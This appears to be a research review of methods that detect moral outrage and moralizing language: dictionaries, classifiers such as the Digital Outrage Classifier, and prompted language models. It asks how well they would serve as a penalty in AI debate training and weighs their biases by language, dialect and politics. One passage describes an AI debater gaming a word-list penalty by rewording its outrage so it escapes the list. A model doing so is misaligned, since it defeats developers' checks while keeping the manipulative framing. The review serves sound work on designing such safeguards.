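Disagreement among instruments doesn't show which of them, if any, is good. Finding out requires comparing them with careful human readers. Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Moral reckoning*, using the passages on migration, culture and the media from six German parties' manifestos for the 2021 federal election, about 18,000 words in all. Two trained coders marked every phrase that presented a value, act or goal as moral or immoral, and found 1,084 and 1,144 of them. Four coders then assigned the phrases to foundations.

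The researchers computed a score for each party on each topic from each coder's markings and compared it with the scores from five word lists. The lists were the three moral foundations dictionaries and the German and English versions of a dictionary made for political texts. The researchers translated the manifestos for the English lists. They left sanctity out of the main comparison because the coders had found no examples of it.

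The two coders' scores correlated at 0.79 to 0.98 on the remaining four foundations. No word list correlated significantly with the coders' scores on all four. The English political dictionary came closest, with significant correlations on every foundation except authority. Its German version, which was applied to the untranslated text, had only weakly significant correlations, on two foundations. Rehbein and colleagues also tried dividing the matches for one foundation by the matches for all foundations, but this formula gave worse results.

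This result doesn't show that word lists fail completely. Six parties and three topics give only 18 data points, so a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, and a list could be moderately related to the coders' scores and still fall short. The coders also agreed less about exact wording than about totals, marking overlapping phrases 75–80% of the time but identical ones less than half the time. Still, a penalty has to work on single speeches, where a list's errors are less likely to cancel out than in a party's whole chapter on migration.

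The individual errors are more instructive than the correlations:

- The original dictionary gave the Green party a high score for authority, partly because of sentences such as "Non-profit journalism needs legal certainty", in which "legal" counted as a match.
- "Sickness" counted toward sanctity in a passage about sick pay for artists.
- "Fighting the causes of flight", a demand to help refugees, counted as a violation of care because of the word "fighting".
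- "Damaging Germany economically" and "preserving Germany's cultural identity" added nothing to the loyalty scores, although the coders saw both as appeals to loyalty.

Word lists miss moralizing language because it often uses ordinary words. Only about 20% of the phrases that the coders marked named an abstract value such as freedom or justice. The rest mostly described acts and goals. False positives are just as likely in passages like those Becker and colleagues collected, all of which contained a moral word although most did not moralize.

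Word lists also don't separate a speaker's own views from views the speaker is reporting. Rehbein and colleagues quote a conservative politician who told parliament that the Greens had already called for "fair digital markets" a year earlier. A word list would count this as the politician's own appeal to fairness, although the politician was only reporting what the Greens wanted. Debaters constantly report their opponents' views. An AI debater that answers "My opponent calls this plan a disgrace, but the clinic figures support it" would be penalized for its opponent's word, and it could avoid the penalty only by not quoting what it rebuts.

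### What a list still offers

Researchers still use word lists despite all this. *A Survey on Modelling Morality for Text Analysis* (Reinig, Becker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 116 papers and found dictionaries or hand-written rules in 25 of them, second only to fine-tuned language models, with 29. Word lists are attractive mainly because looking up words takes almost no computing power, even over millions of training debates, and nobody has to label examples or train a model. The same speech also gets the same score every time.

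The other advantage is that anyone can see how the score came about. The program can print the words that triggered a penalty, and a developer who sees "benefit" among them can delete it from the list in a minute. Outside critics can check the entries too, because the original dictionary can be downloaded from the theory's website, under *Other materials*. An error inside a trained model is much harder to find and fix.

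A developer can also write a narrower list. The dictionaries above are meant to cover all of morality, so they contain words like "nurse" and "legal". A list restricted to "disgrace", "despicable", "shameful" and similar words would leave most neutral sentences unflagged but miss more outrage. Stecker and Hopp, Rehbein and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues tested broad dictionaries, so we can infer little from their results about how well a short outrage list would agree with human readers.

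But if anyone can inspect the rule, so can the debater. It may replace "disgrace" with a reason, as the developer hopes. Or it may say "No decent person puts a price on a child's life", which lowers the score on the three-word list from 1/12 to 0 but leaves the unthinkability framing intact. Keeping the list secret would not help for long, because training rewards any substitution that keeps the judge's vote and avoids the penalty, even if the debater has never seen the list.

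## Detection by trained classifiers and language models

A classifier could detect "No decent person puts a price on a child's life" because it learns from whole texts instead of looking up words. Developers can train one on thousands of human-labelled examples, or they can prompt a general language model with a written definition and ask whether a speech fits it. Either way, the detector reproduces somebody's judgment of what counts as outraged or moralizing, so its quality depends as much on the labels or definition as on the model.

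### The Digital Outrage Classifier

Brady and colleagues built the Digital Outrage Classifier to analyze 12.7 million tweets for their 2021 study of how social media users learn to express outrage. They trained it on 26,000 tweets from five American controversies.

| Controversy | Tweets | Share labelled as outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court | 16,000 | 52% |
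| Ban on transgender people in the military | 2,500 | 53% |
| Covington students filmed facing a Native American man | 2,500 | 26% |
| Actor Jussie Smollett's allegedly staged attack | 2,500 | 23% |
| United Airlines' forcible removal of a passenger | 2,500 | 20% |

Ten annotators, five liberals and five conservatives, were trained on the study's three-part definition of outrage (violation, emotion and blame) and rated each Kavanaugh tweet. Their combined ratings had a reliability of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. Politics made little difference to agreement, since mixed groups of five were about as reliable (0.69) as groups of five who shared an ideology (0.70). Experts labelled the remaining 10,000 tweets.

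The classifier first converts each word of a tweet into a vector, as the embedding methods do. A recurrent network then reads the vectors one at a time and updates a running summary after each, so word order can affect the result. The network uses the final summary to estimate how likely the tweet is to express outrage. During training, the program compares this estimate with the human label and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

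Brady and colleagues tested the classifier by repeatedly training it on four fifths of the tweets and scoring it on the remaining fifth. Its accuracy was 75% and its F1 was 0.71. About 44% of the tweets had an outrage label, so a program that always answered "no outrage" would have been right about 56% of the time.

They also compared the classifier with eight experts on 500 tweets. The experts' group reliability was 0.88, and it averaged 0.87 when the classifier replaced one of them. This small drop is weaker evidence for the classifier than it seems, because the other seven experts keep the figure high. Replacing one expert with random guesses would still have left it at roughly 0.82.

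The classifier measures something narrower than negativity. Its output correlated only weakly with that of a standard negative-sentiment detector (Kendall's τ = 0.11), so a developer could not substitute an ordinary sentiment tool for it.

Debate speeches would probably be harder to classify than these tweets. In Brady and colleagues' examples, the outraged tweets call a senator a disgrace or an actor a liar, while the tweets without outrage include a link to an airline advertisement and a request for more memes. A plain debate speech is about the same subject as an outraged one and may be just as critical of the other side. Brady and colleagues warn that the classifier may not work well on other platforms or topics, and that users should validate it on new material first. They add that its estimates of change over time may be more accurate than any single estimate, but a debate penalty would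 rely on a single estimate for each speech.

### Whose outrage the labels record

The annotators could see only the words, so their labels record how outraged a tweet looked to a reader. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users in real time how outraged they were when they posted, then had observers judge the same messages. The observers systematically inferred more intense outrage than the writers reported, and the gap was larger among observers who spent more time learning about politics on social media.

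A debate penalty is meant to protect the judge, who is also a reader, so it doesn't matter whether an AI debater feels anything. Labels that record how a speech looks to readers are therefore closer to what the developer needs, though they would be seriously flawed as a measure of feelings.

An annotator who spends hours a day on political arguments might see contempt in "The board has ignored the children who will fall ill", while a judge sees only criticism. A classifier trained on that annotator's labels would then penalize bluntness that had no effect on the judge. Collecting labels from people who resemble the judge would be safer, and measuring which passages change the judge's verdicts would be better still. When the judge is an AI model, human labels may be a poor guide to what influences it.

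We can't tell from the study how many of the 26,000 labels are affected, because it compared degrees of felt outrage, whereas the classifier's annotators decided only whether a tweet expressed outrage.

### Prompted models and the Moralization Corpus

Moralization is harder to detect than outrage because it can be calm and partly unstated. Becker and colleagues assembled 11,503 German passages, each about five sentences long, from seven kinds of text, including parliamentary debates, letters to the editor and court reports. Two annotators with a background in linguistics independently decided whether each passage contained moralization. Their agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

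That is high for such a subjective question, but even trained readers miss many moralizations. When three experts rechecked the test-set passages first judged neutral, they found 278 more moralizations. The final test set contains about 700.

Becker and colleagues then gave the test passages to five language models, with seven prompts. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 for moralizing passages and the F1 for neutral ones.

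| Model | Short instruction | Best of the seven prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Command A (Cohere) | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The definition in the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. Detailed prompts explained what counts as a moral value, an implicit demand and a link between them. Adding ten worked examples or asking the model to explain itself did not consistently improve scores further, and the examples lowered Mistral's score. The right-hand column slightly overstates performance because it uses the prompt that turned out best for each model. But nobody had fine-tuned these models on the corpus, and today's models are much stronger.

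Better models cannot remove the disagreement among people, though. Five annotators and all the models judged the same 150 passages using the same detailed instructions:

| Who judged | Share of passages labelled as moralizing |
|---|---|
| Language models | 59% |
| Experts on the project | 38% |
| Student assistants | 23–24% |

Becker and colleagues think experience with the project broadened the experts' idea of moralization, while the students' idea was closer to the everyday one. A developer who trained a detector on the students' labels would therefore penalize far fewer speeches than one who used the models' labels, even with the same written definition.

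The models made 729 false positives and 85 false negatives across all the prompts, measured against the majority of the five annotators. Part of this imbalance comes from the reference labels. Two of the annotators were students, so a passage that neither student flagged counted as moralizing only if all three experts flagged it. Still, many of the false positives were plain mistakes. Models flagged passages that contained words like "duty" or "responsibility" in descriptions or quotations. One such passage, from a history book, described the dead of two world wars and the recklessness of politicians without demanding anything.

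Other false positives were borderline cases or passages that lacked context. Borderline cases made up a larger share of the errors for the three stronger models, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral had the most trouble with neutral passages. Missing context should be less of a problem in a debate, where the detector can be given the whole exchange.

Most false negatives came from missed demands, and 43 of the 51 missed demands were implicit. Typically the writer described something bad and left the reader to conclude that somebody should change it. In the hospital debate, a speaker might say, "The hospital gave her its word, and now it has found a cheaper use for the money." The sentence contains no explicit demand, but it is clear which way the speaker wants the board to vote.

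Surface features seem to explain much of the agreement between the models and people. Among the passages that at least 80% of both groups called moralizing, 90% had five or more moral words and 71% had a modal verb such as "should" or "must". Among those that both groups called neutral, the figures were 25% and 22%.

Even a perfect moralization detector would be a doubtful basis for a penalty. It would flag the plain speech in the hospital debate for citing the promise to the patient, which is a reason the judge should hear. The detector would be more useful as part of a test that also checked for contempt or a refusal to compare the options.

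### Do language models miss moral content?

Two 2025 papers by Skórski and Landowska report seemingly opposite results on how well prompted language models detect moral content. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* found that prompted models missed much more moral content than a smaller model fine-tuned for the task. *Beyond Human Judgment* found that prompted models missed much less than human annotators did. Both papers tested Claude Sonnet 4 and used tweets and Reddit comments that people had labelled for the five moral foundations. The second also used news passages.

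| Foundation | Missed by Claude Sonnet 4 on Reddit, *The Moral Gap* | Missed by Claude Sonnet 4 on Reddit, *Beyond Human Judgment* |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 31.6% | 5.3% |
| Fairness | 49.3% | 12.3% |
| Loyalty | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Authority | 57.3% | 16.5% |
| Sanctity | 69.5% | 7.9% |

The main difference is how the papers decided what the right answer was. In *The Moral Gap*, a comment counted as being about loyalty if any one annotator said so. *Beyond Human Judgment* instead estimated the probability that it was about loyalty, taking into account how reliable each annotator seemed to be. If π is the share of comments that are really about loyalty, then

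P(loyalty | labels) ∝ π × the probability that each annotator would give their label to a loyalty comment, multiplied together

and the same calculation, with 1 − π and the corresponding probabilities, applies to comments that are not about loyalty.

If one comment in five is about loyalty, and each annotator flags half of these and wrongly flags a tenth of the rest, the probability that a comment is about loyalty depends on how many annotators flag it. When only one of three does, the calculation gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 for comments about loyalty and 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.065 for the rest, so the probability is 0.025 / 0.090, or about 28%. When two do, it rises to about 78%. A model that labels a comment with one flag as not about loyalty is wrong under the any-annotator rule, but probably right by this calculation.

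The papers also compared the language models with different baselines. *The Moral Gap* used a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, which was trained on labels made with the any-annotator rule and so learned to label text as moral as broadly as the test did. *Beyond Human Judgment* used individual people, who missed 52.7% of the moral content on average. The language models missed only 19.4%, but their false positive rate was higher, at 16.1% compared with 10.1% for people.

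I don't think the second result proves that models read moral language better than people do. The analysis treated the model under test as an additional annotator, so its own answers helped determine the correct labels it was scored against. The Reddit comments had only three or four human labels each on average, so one extra vote carried considerable weight. Skorski and Landowska asked an outside expert to check posts in which the models had found far more moral content than people had, and the expert mostly sided with the models. But one of their examples is a comment asking whether France's president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator", which Claude marked for care, fairness and authority. A debater who asked a similarly blunt policy question would not necessarily be moralizing at the judge.

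The advantage of fine-tuning also shrinks on unfamiliar material. Skórski and Landowska trained DeBERTa on either tweets or Reddit comments and tested it on the other. This is the most relevant test because debate speeches are unlike both. When the task was only to detect whether a text had any moral content, DeBERTa's F1 on Reddit comments was 0.78, the same as Claude Sonnet 4's. On tweets, it was 0.90, compared with 0.88 for Claude.

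A prompt designed to make Claude Sonnet 4 more sensitive cut the share of moral Reddit comments it missed from 18% to 7%, but raised the share of non-moral comments it flagged from 37% to 63%. In a debate about an ethical question, nearly every speech has some moral content, so a detector that finds all of it would give plain and outraged speeches about the same score.

### A classifier trained on AI debates

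*A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling* (Ji, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to the proposed use. Its classifier was trained on speeches that AI models wrote for simulated debates, and it gives each speech a score from 0 to 1, as a debate penalty requires.

They started with 146 controversial topics and had GPT-4o write two opposing positions on each. Two AI agents then argued the positions for up to five rounds. The instructions told the agents to use or to avoid one of four strategies:

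- Causal arguments explain or predict consequences.
- Empirical arguments rely on evidence such as statistics or examples.
- Emotional arguments use arousing language to express or evoke feelings.
- Moral arguments rely on ideas such as justice, duty or the greater good.

Another agent checked whether each speech followed its instruction and could send it back for revision up to twice. This produced 11,420 speeches averaging 63 words, a little longer than the two speeches in the hospital debate.

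Next, GPT-4o rated every speech on each strategy from 1 to 5. It did this five times, each time in the role of a person with a different age, education and political affiliation, among other traits. Ji and colleagues averaged the five ratings and rescaled the average linearly to between 0 and 1, so a 3 ("uncertain") becomes 0.5. Finally, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, to predict these scores from the text.

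To test the result, they asked 355 college-educated people to rate some of the speeches and averaged at least three people's ratings for each speech. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two sets of scores put the speeches in the same order.

| Score | Correlation with GPT-4o's ratings | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Emotional | 0.89 | 0.64 |

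The classifier matches GPT-4o almost perfectly but human readers only moderately well, so a developer who looked only at the first column would greatly overestimate its agreement with people.

The second column may understate it, because the human ratings were noisy. Even after training and a quiz, pairs of raters had an average kappa of only 0.15 on the five-point scale and 0.32 when Ji and colleagues reduced the ratings to yes or no. With agreement this low, averaging several people's ratings is better than relying on one person's. For the moral strategy, a single GPT-4o rating correlated more closely with the consensus of the other raters (0.61) than a single person's rating did (0.39).

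The classifier also worked well on new subjects. When Ji and colleagues trained a version on political topics only and tested it on non-political ones, its moral scores still correlated at 0.92 with GPT-4o's. The classifier worked less well on real speech. On excerpts from US presidential debates, its scores for the four strategies correlated at 0.57 to 0.62 with people's ratings.

Speeches from a debater trained to win might be even harder to classify. The agents in the simulation were explicitly told to use or avoid a strategy, and another agent made them revise speeches that didn't do this clearly enough. This should produce clear examples of each kind, but training a debater to win doesn't reward it for making its tactics so easy to recognize.

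The scores also don't measure outrage specifically. A calm appeal to duty counts as moral, and an expression of hope counts as emotional. Ji and colleagues did not score indignation separately, and they leave finer distinctions between emotions to future research. A developer could penalize speeches that score high on both scales, though Ji and colleagues did not test this. It would spare most calm appeals to duty, but an outraged speech might score high on only one scale, because their scheme counts language about harm or betrayal as moral argument and reserves the emotional category for appeals that pass no judgment.

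### Newer detectors

Most other recent detectors detect moral foundations. Mformer, the classifier that Nguyen and colleagues compared with word lists, is RoBERTa fine-tuned on 87,135 tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments. It beat earlier methods by 4 to 12% in AUC on similar texts, and by up to 17% on four other collections. Most of its labels follow the any-annotator rule, so it learned a broad definition of moral content. MoralBERT, which appeared in the comparison of party manifestos, was trained only on tweets.

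*Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) introduced a detector called CHARM and compared it with these two and with prompted models. CHARM starts from Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, and adds scores from a dictionary based on a theory of morality as cooperation, phrases that people highlighted as the reason for a moral label, and labels for hate speech.

One of the nine test collections consists of 320 arguments for and against positions on 16 debate topics. None of the detectors had trained on it.

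| Detector | Method | F1 on tweets | F1 on debate arguments | AUC on debate arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHARM | Fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Mformer | Fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| MoralBERT | Fine-tuned | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| MoVa | Prompted | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 32B | Prompted | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

The fine-tuned detectors all did worse on debate arguments than on tweets, which supports Brady and colleagues' warning about moving a classifier to new material. The high AUC and low F1 are compatible because AUC depends only on how a detector ranks texts, whereas F1 also depends on the threshold for flagging a text and on how common the moral foundation is. A penalty proportional to the detector's score would not need a threshold, so the ranking matters more for it.

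CHARM also recovers some of the transparency of word lists, because it can mark the phrases behind a decision. The marked phrases overlapped fairly well with those that people had highlighted (0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.14 for a version trained without the highlights), and removing them changed the prediction more than it did for that version. A developer could use the marked phrases to find out why a harmless speech lost reward.

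Cost also matters when training involves millions of speeches. Fu and Rizoiu put the price of MoVa at about $0.066 per 1,000 input tokens, so a million speeches of 300 tokens would cost about $20,000. CHARM has no such fee because developers can run it on their own hardware. Fu and Rizoiu caution against relying on models like theirs alone for high-stakes decisions, in moderation or elsewhere.

Detectors of moral emotions measure something closer to outrage than detectors of moral foundations do. *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* (2026) describes classifiers, trained on parallel Korean and English labels, that distinguish condemnation of others from concern for their suffering, praise of others and emotions about oneself. It also extends them to images. The distinction would be useful in the hospital debate, where both sides have good reason to express concern for sick children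 but no need to express contempt for each other.

### When outrage is rare

A detector's published scores also depend on how common outrage was in its test data. For example, a detector might catch 75% of outraged speeches (its sensitivity) and leave 75% of the others unflagged (its specificity). These figures are assumptions, but they fit the Digital Outrage Classifier fairly well, since they would give an F1 of about 0.72 if 44% of texts were outraged.

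Now suppose that only 10% of debate speeches are outraged. Of 1,000 speeches, 100 are outraged and the detector flags 75 of them. It also flags a quarter of the other 900, which is 225. Only 75 of the 300 flags are right, so precision is 25%. In general, if p is the share of speeches that are outraged,

precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

| Share of speeches that are outraged | Correct flags per 1,000 speeches | False flags per 1,000 speeches | Precision |
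|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 330 | 140 | 70% |
| 10% | 75 | 225 | 25% |
| 1% | 7.5 | 247.5 | 3% |

Precision therefore falls as the penalty reduces outrage. If training cut outrage from 10% of speeches to 1%, almost every remaining flag would be false, even with the same detector. For 90% of flags to be correct when 10% of speeches contain outrage, the detector would need a specificity of about 99%, far higher than any of these studies suggests.

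A penalty with low precision can still discourage outrage if the false positives are random. If each flag also subtracts the same amount of reward, an outraged speech loses three times as much on average as a plain one. In the Moralization Corpus, however, the false positives clustered on passages that used moral words neutrally. A debater who has to discuss what the hospital promised, or what it owes its patients, would therefore be flagged more often than an opponent who only has to discuss the budget.

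## Unequal errors across languages, cultures, politics and moral positions

A detector's average accuracy can hide large differences between groups of speeches. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of the harmless speeches on one side of a debate and 40% on the other, and both sides speak equally often, its overall false positive rate is 25%. One debater then wrongly loses four times as much reward as the other. Errors spread evenly across both sides would mainly add noise to training, but unequal errors steer it toward the answers, languages and ways of speaking that the detector scores low.

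### Language and culture

Most of the labelled text used to build these detectors is in English. A developer who wants to run debates in another language can translate a word list, translate the speeches into English, or use a model that processes the language directly.

Translating a word list seems to lose the most, judging by the weak correlations Stecker and Hopp found between translated dictionaries and the English original. Translation can also change how often texts match the list. In *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media*, Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2021) applied the original moral foundations dictionary and its Japanese version to tweets that contained words such as "moral" or "immoral" in either language. About 36% of the English tweets and 43% of the Japanese ones contained a word from at least one foundation. Among the matching tweets, the Japanese ones scored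 higher on fairness, loyalty and purity, and the English ones scored higher on care and authority.

Singh and colleagues interpret these results as cultural differences, but the word lists could account for some of the gap. The Japanese list has 718 entries, while the English one has only 324, including general moral terms. A developer who used both lists with the same penalty weight might penalize Japanese debaters more because their list is longer.

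Translating whole texts works better. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) had Claude Sonnet translate 51,744 English tweets and Reddit posts into Polish, for about $200. People had already labelled the originals for the five moral foundations. Skórski used those labels to train one simple classifier on the English texts and another on the Polish ones, then compared their AUC. Across each platform as a whole, the Polish classifier's AUC was only 0.001 to 0.019 lower, depending on the foundation. The largest drop in any single collection of tweets was 0.047. Skórski found dialect-heavy posts the hardest to translate.

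A classifier could evidently still detect the moral content after translation. But the labels came from readers of the English versions, so the experiment can't show whether Polish readers would see the same content. The translations also sometimes changed the tone, as when a neutral phrase about sleeping with someone became coarse in Polish. Such changes would probably affect an outrage detector more than a detector of moral foundations.

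Cheng and Hale (2025), in *Beyond English*, had much less success translating in the other direction. They tested several methods on sentences from Chinese news sites. Native speakers had assigned each sentence to one moral foundation.

| Method | F1 | Share of sentences in which it found any moral content |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.27 | 100% |
| Chinese moral dictionary | 0.43 | 64% |
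| Google Translate into English, then Mformer | 0.47 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on English examples and their Chinese translations | 0.74 | 72% |

The F1 scores leave out sentences in which a method found nothing, so they make the dictionary and Llama look better than they are. The fine-tuned model still did far better than the others. On loyalty, Mformer scored 0.21 on the translated sentences, slightly below random guessing.

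Two differences in design could explain why translation looks so much worse here than in the Polish study. Skórski trained a new classifier on the translated texts, whereas Cheng and Hale applied a detector trained on English originals to translations. Cheng and Hale also used Google Translate, which gave a word-for-word translation of a Chinese idiom for staging an accident to claim compensation, losing the accusation of fraud.

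The fine-tuned model handled idioms better but still mislabelled some Chinese moral concepts. Native speakers tended to label passages about filial piety, the duty to respect and care for one's elders, as authority, while models often labelled them only as care. This confusion would do little harm to a debate penalty that merged all the foundations into one score, because the passage would count as moral either way. A model that found no moral content at all would do more harm, because it would exempt some speeches from the penalty.

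Models do not always perform best in English, though. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,000 tweets in four languages and asked Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini to identify hate speech and name the moral categories in each tweet. The table shows the best result for each language across both models and three prompts.

| Language | Tweets | F1 for hate speech | F1 for moral categories |
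|---|---|---|---|
| English | 704 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 621 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Persian | 608 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Portuguese | 1,067 | 0.76 | 0.32 |

The moral scores are low even though Trager and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched any of a tweet's labels (up to three). Newer models might well do better. The ranking of the languages means little, because the tweets came from different sources and only the Portuguese ones had more than one annotator. In the other languages, one unusual annotator could make the whole language look hard.

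*Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* measured something closer to outrage, in Korean and English. Native speakers labelled the moral emotions in the titles and thumbnail images of YouTube news videos. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.75 for Korean and 0.53 for English. A model fine-tuned on 300 examples per language then detected condemnation of others with a macro F1 of 0.80 in Korean and 0.72 in English. The researchers suggest that Korean thumbnails were easier to label because they often contain captions that make the emotion explicit. That advantage would disappear in a debate without images, but the result shows that a developer can't assume English will have the fewest errors.

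An AI judge may also be less accurate in some languages than in others. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 13 open-weight models whether actions in moral dilemmas were permissible and compared their answers with those of native speakers. The F1 score was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The study tested moral judgment, not detection, but a developer who used one model for both judging and detection could make Hindi debates less reliable through errors in each.

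### Dialect

Detectors can also treat varieties of the same language differently. Most of the evidence concerns African American English and detectors of toxic language, such as insults and hate speech. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues found that models trained on popular hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Annotators labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when told the likely dialect, so part of the problem was that they had misread the tweets.

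Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five datasets and found that all of them tended to label tweets in African American English as abusive more often than tweets in Standard American English. One cause was that many tweets in African American English contained words the classifiers had learned to associate with hate or insults, whatever the speaker meant by them.

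The labels in such datasets can differ greatly by dialect. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) reports that in one collection of 87,371 tweets, 84% of those that a program identified as African American English were labeled toxic, compared with 26% of those in standard English. This gap may not all be labeling error, because some of the tweets may have been toxic and the program may have misidentified some dialects. But a classifier trained on these labels can improve its training score by treating the dialect itself as a sign of toxicity.

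*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) tested five widely used toxicity and sentiment tools on YouTube and Twitter posts and on transcripts of spoken interviews, and still found bias in most of them. Google's Perspective tool gave a higher toxicity score to a complaint ending "The police murder us" than to the sentence "African-Americans deserve to die respectfully." This error is especially relevant to debate, because a penalty based on these scores would be heavier for an accusation of wrongdoing than for a politely worded endorsement of it.

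Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that another popular model, toxic-bert, gave texts in African American English toxicity scores that were on average 1.8 times those of texts in standard English. Ghimire is more concerned about the moderator's threshold, which turns a biased score into a deleted post. A debate penalty proportional to the score has no threshold, so even a small bias would slightly reduce the reward every time.

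Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, are the closest comparison to a debate penalty. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on paired texts in African American Language (AAL) and mainstream English. The models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on the AAL texts and often scored them lower. They also favored replies in mainstream English when the user had written in AAL.

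None of these studies tested a detector of moral outrage, so the size of its bias is unknown. AI debaters mostly write standard English by default, so dialect would matter more when a debater quotes a patient or a witness. A biased penalty could teach the debater to paraphrase such people or leave them out.

Developers can reduce the bias during training. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training, in which one network learns to detect hate speech while a second learns to predict the dialect from the first network's internal representation of the text. The first network gets a better training score when the second predicts wrongly, so it learns to rely less on dialect. This substantially reduced false positives on African American English and barely affected the detection of hate speech.

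### Politics

Political opponents often use the same moral words for different ideas. Kraft and Klemmensen (2023), in *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric*, studied American and British political speeches. They took each sentence containing a word from the second moral foundations dictionary, removed that word, and turned the rest into a vector. Comparing these vectors shows whether liberals and conservatives talk about similar things when they invoke, say, fairness.

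The two sides used similar moral words but in different contexts. The contexts differed most for loyalty in the United States and for fairness in the United Kingdom, and the difference seemed larger when politicians addressed their own supporters. Kraft and Klemmensen quote the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's observation that fairness often means equality on the left and proportionality on the right.

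In the hospital debate, one speaker might say that a fair system gives every child the same chance, and another that a fair system honors what the patient's family paid into it. A word list would give "fair" the same score in both. A classifier could score them differently if its training examples mostly used the word in one of these senses. Replacing a word list with a classifier could therefore introduce a political bias while improving average accuracy.

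One side may also simply moralize more. *Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites* (Wang and Inbar, 2020) used DDR to score 687,360 tweets that members of Congress posted between January 2016 and January 2018. Democrats scored 0.19 to 0.39 standard deviations higher than Republicans in all ten categories (upholding and violating each of the five foundations). Moral language increased in both parties after Donald Trump won the presidency, but it increased more among Democrats in nine of the ten categories.

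This does not seem to be a fixed trait of Democrats. In 2.6 million congressional speeches from 1981 to 2017, members of both parties used more of most kinds of moral language when they were in the minority. If AI debaters learn the same pattern from human writing, a penalty on moral language could penalize critics of an existing policy more than its defenders. Even a perfectly accurate detector would not prevent this, because the critics would actually be using more moral language.

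Annotators' own views can also affect the labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites later work by Sap and colleagues in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. The annotators of the Digital Outrage Classifier showed almost no political divide, but they labelled tweets about a single controversy.

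Developers usually merge the annotators' labels into one answer per text, which hides these disagreements. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, instead trained a model to predict how each of 23 annotators would label a tweet. For each foundation, the label could be virtue, vice or absent. The model first gives the tweet a score for each label, written as the vector l. It then adds annotator j's general leaning toward each label, B_j, and converts the sum into probabilities:

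probabilities = softmax(l + B_j)

Suppose a tweet's text alone makes "vice" and "absent" equally likely and rules out "virtue". An annotator with a leaning of +1 toward "vice" would choose it 73% of the time, and one with a leaning of −1 would choose it 27% of the time. The first annotator would therefore usually label the tweet as moralized, and the second usually would not.

Adding these leanings raised the average macro F1 for individual annotators' labels from 62.6 to 66.8 on a 100-point scale. A larger version that also modeled each annotator's reactions to different features of the text reached 72.8. The improvement was greatest for authority and purity. Much of the disagreement was therefore predictable and not just due to carelessness.

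Ren and colleagues did not have data on the annotators' politics, so they couldn't test whether political outlook explained the differences. The larger model also did worse than an ordinary one when they combined its 23 predictions into the single label that a debate penalty would need. A developer might still use such a model to predict how many annotators would flag a speech, and penalize it only if nearly all of them would. This would miss some outrage, but the penalty would depend less on who labelled the data.

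### When the moral claim is the argument

In a debate about values, moral language may be part of the reasoning. "Stopping the treatment would violate her rights" is a reason to continue the treatment, and the speaker can't give that reason without some moral term. A cost-benefit argument can rely mostly on numbers, so a detector that responds to moral vocabulary could penalize a duty-based argument more, even if both speakers are honest and calm.

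The bias could also run the other way, since speeches about preventing disease tend to mention harm and suffering. The direction depends on the detector and the question, and none of the studies above compared duty-based with cost-benefit speeches.

The AI judge may also favor some kinds of moral reasoning over others. Farid and colleagues had one model, Qwen3.5-27B, explain its moral judgments and another model classify the explanations. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by their consequences, was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, one of the six tested, where duty-based reasoning was the most common. A debater who appeals to a promise might therefore face a judge inclined toward reasoning about consequences and also lose reward for mentioning the promise.

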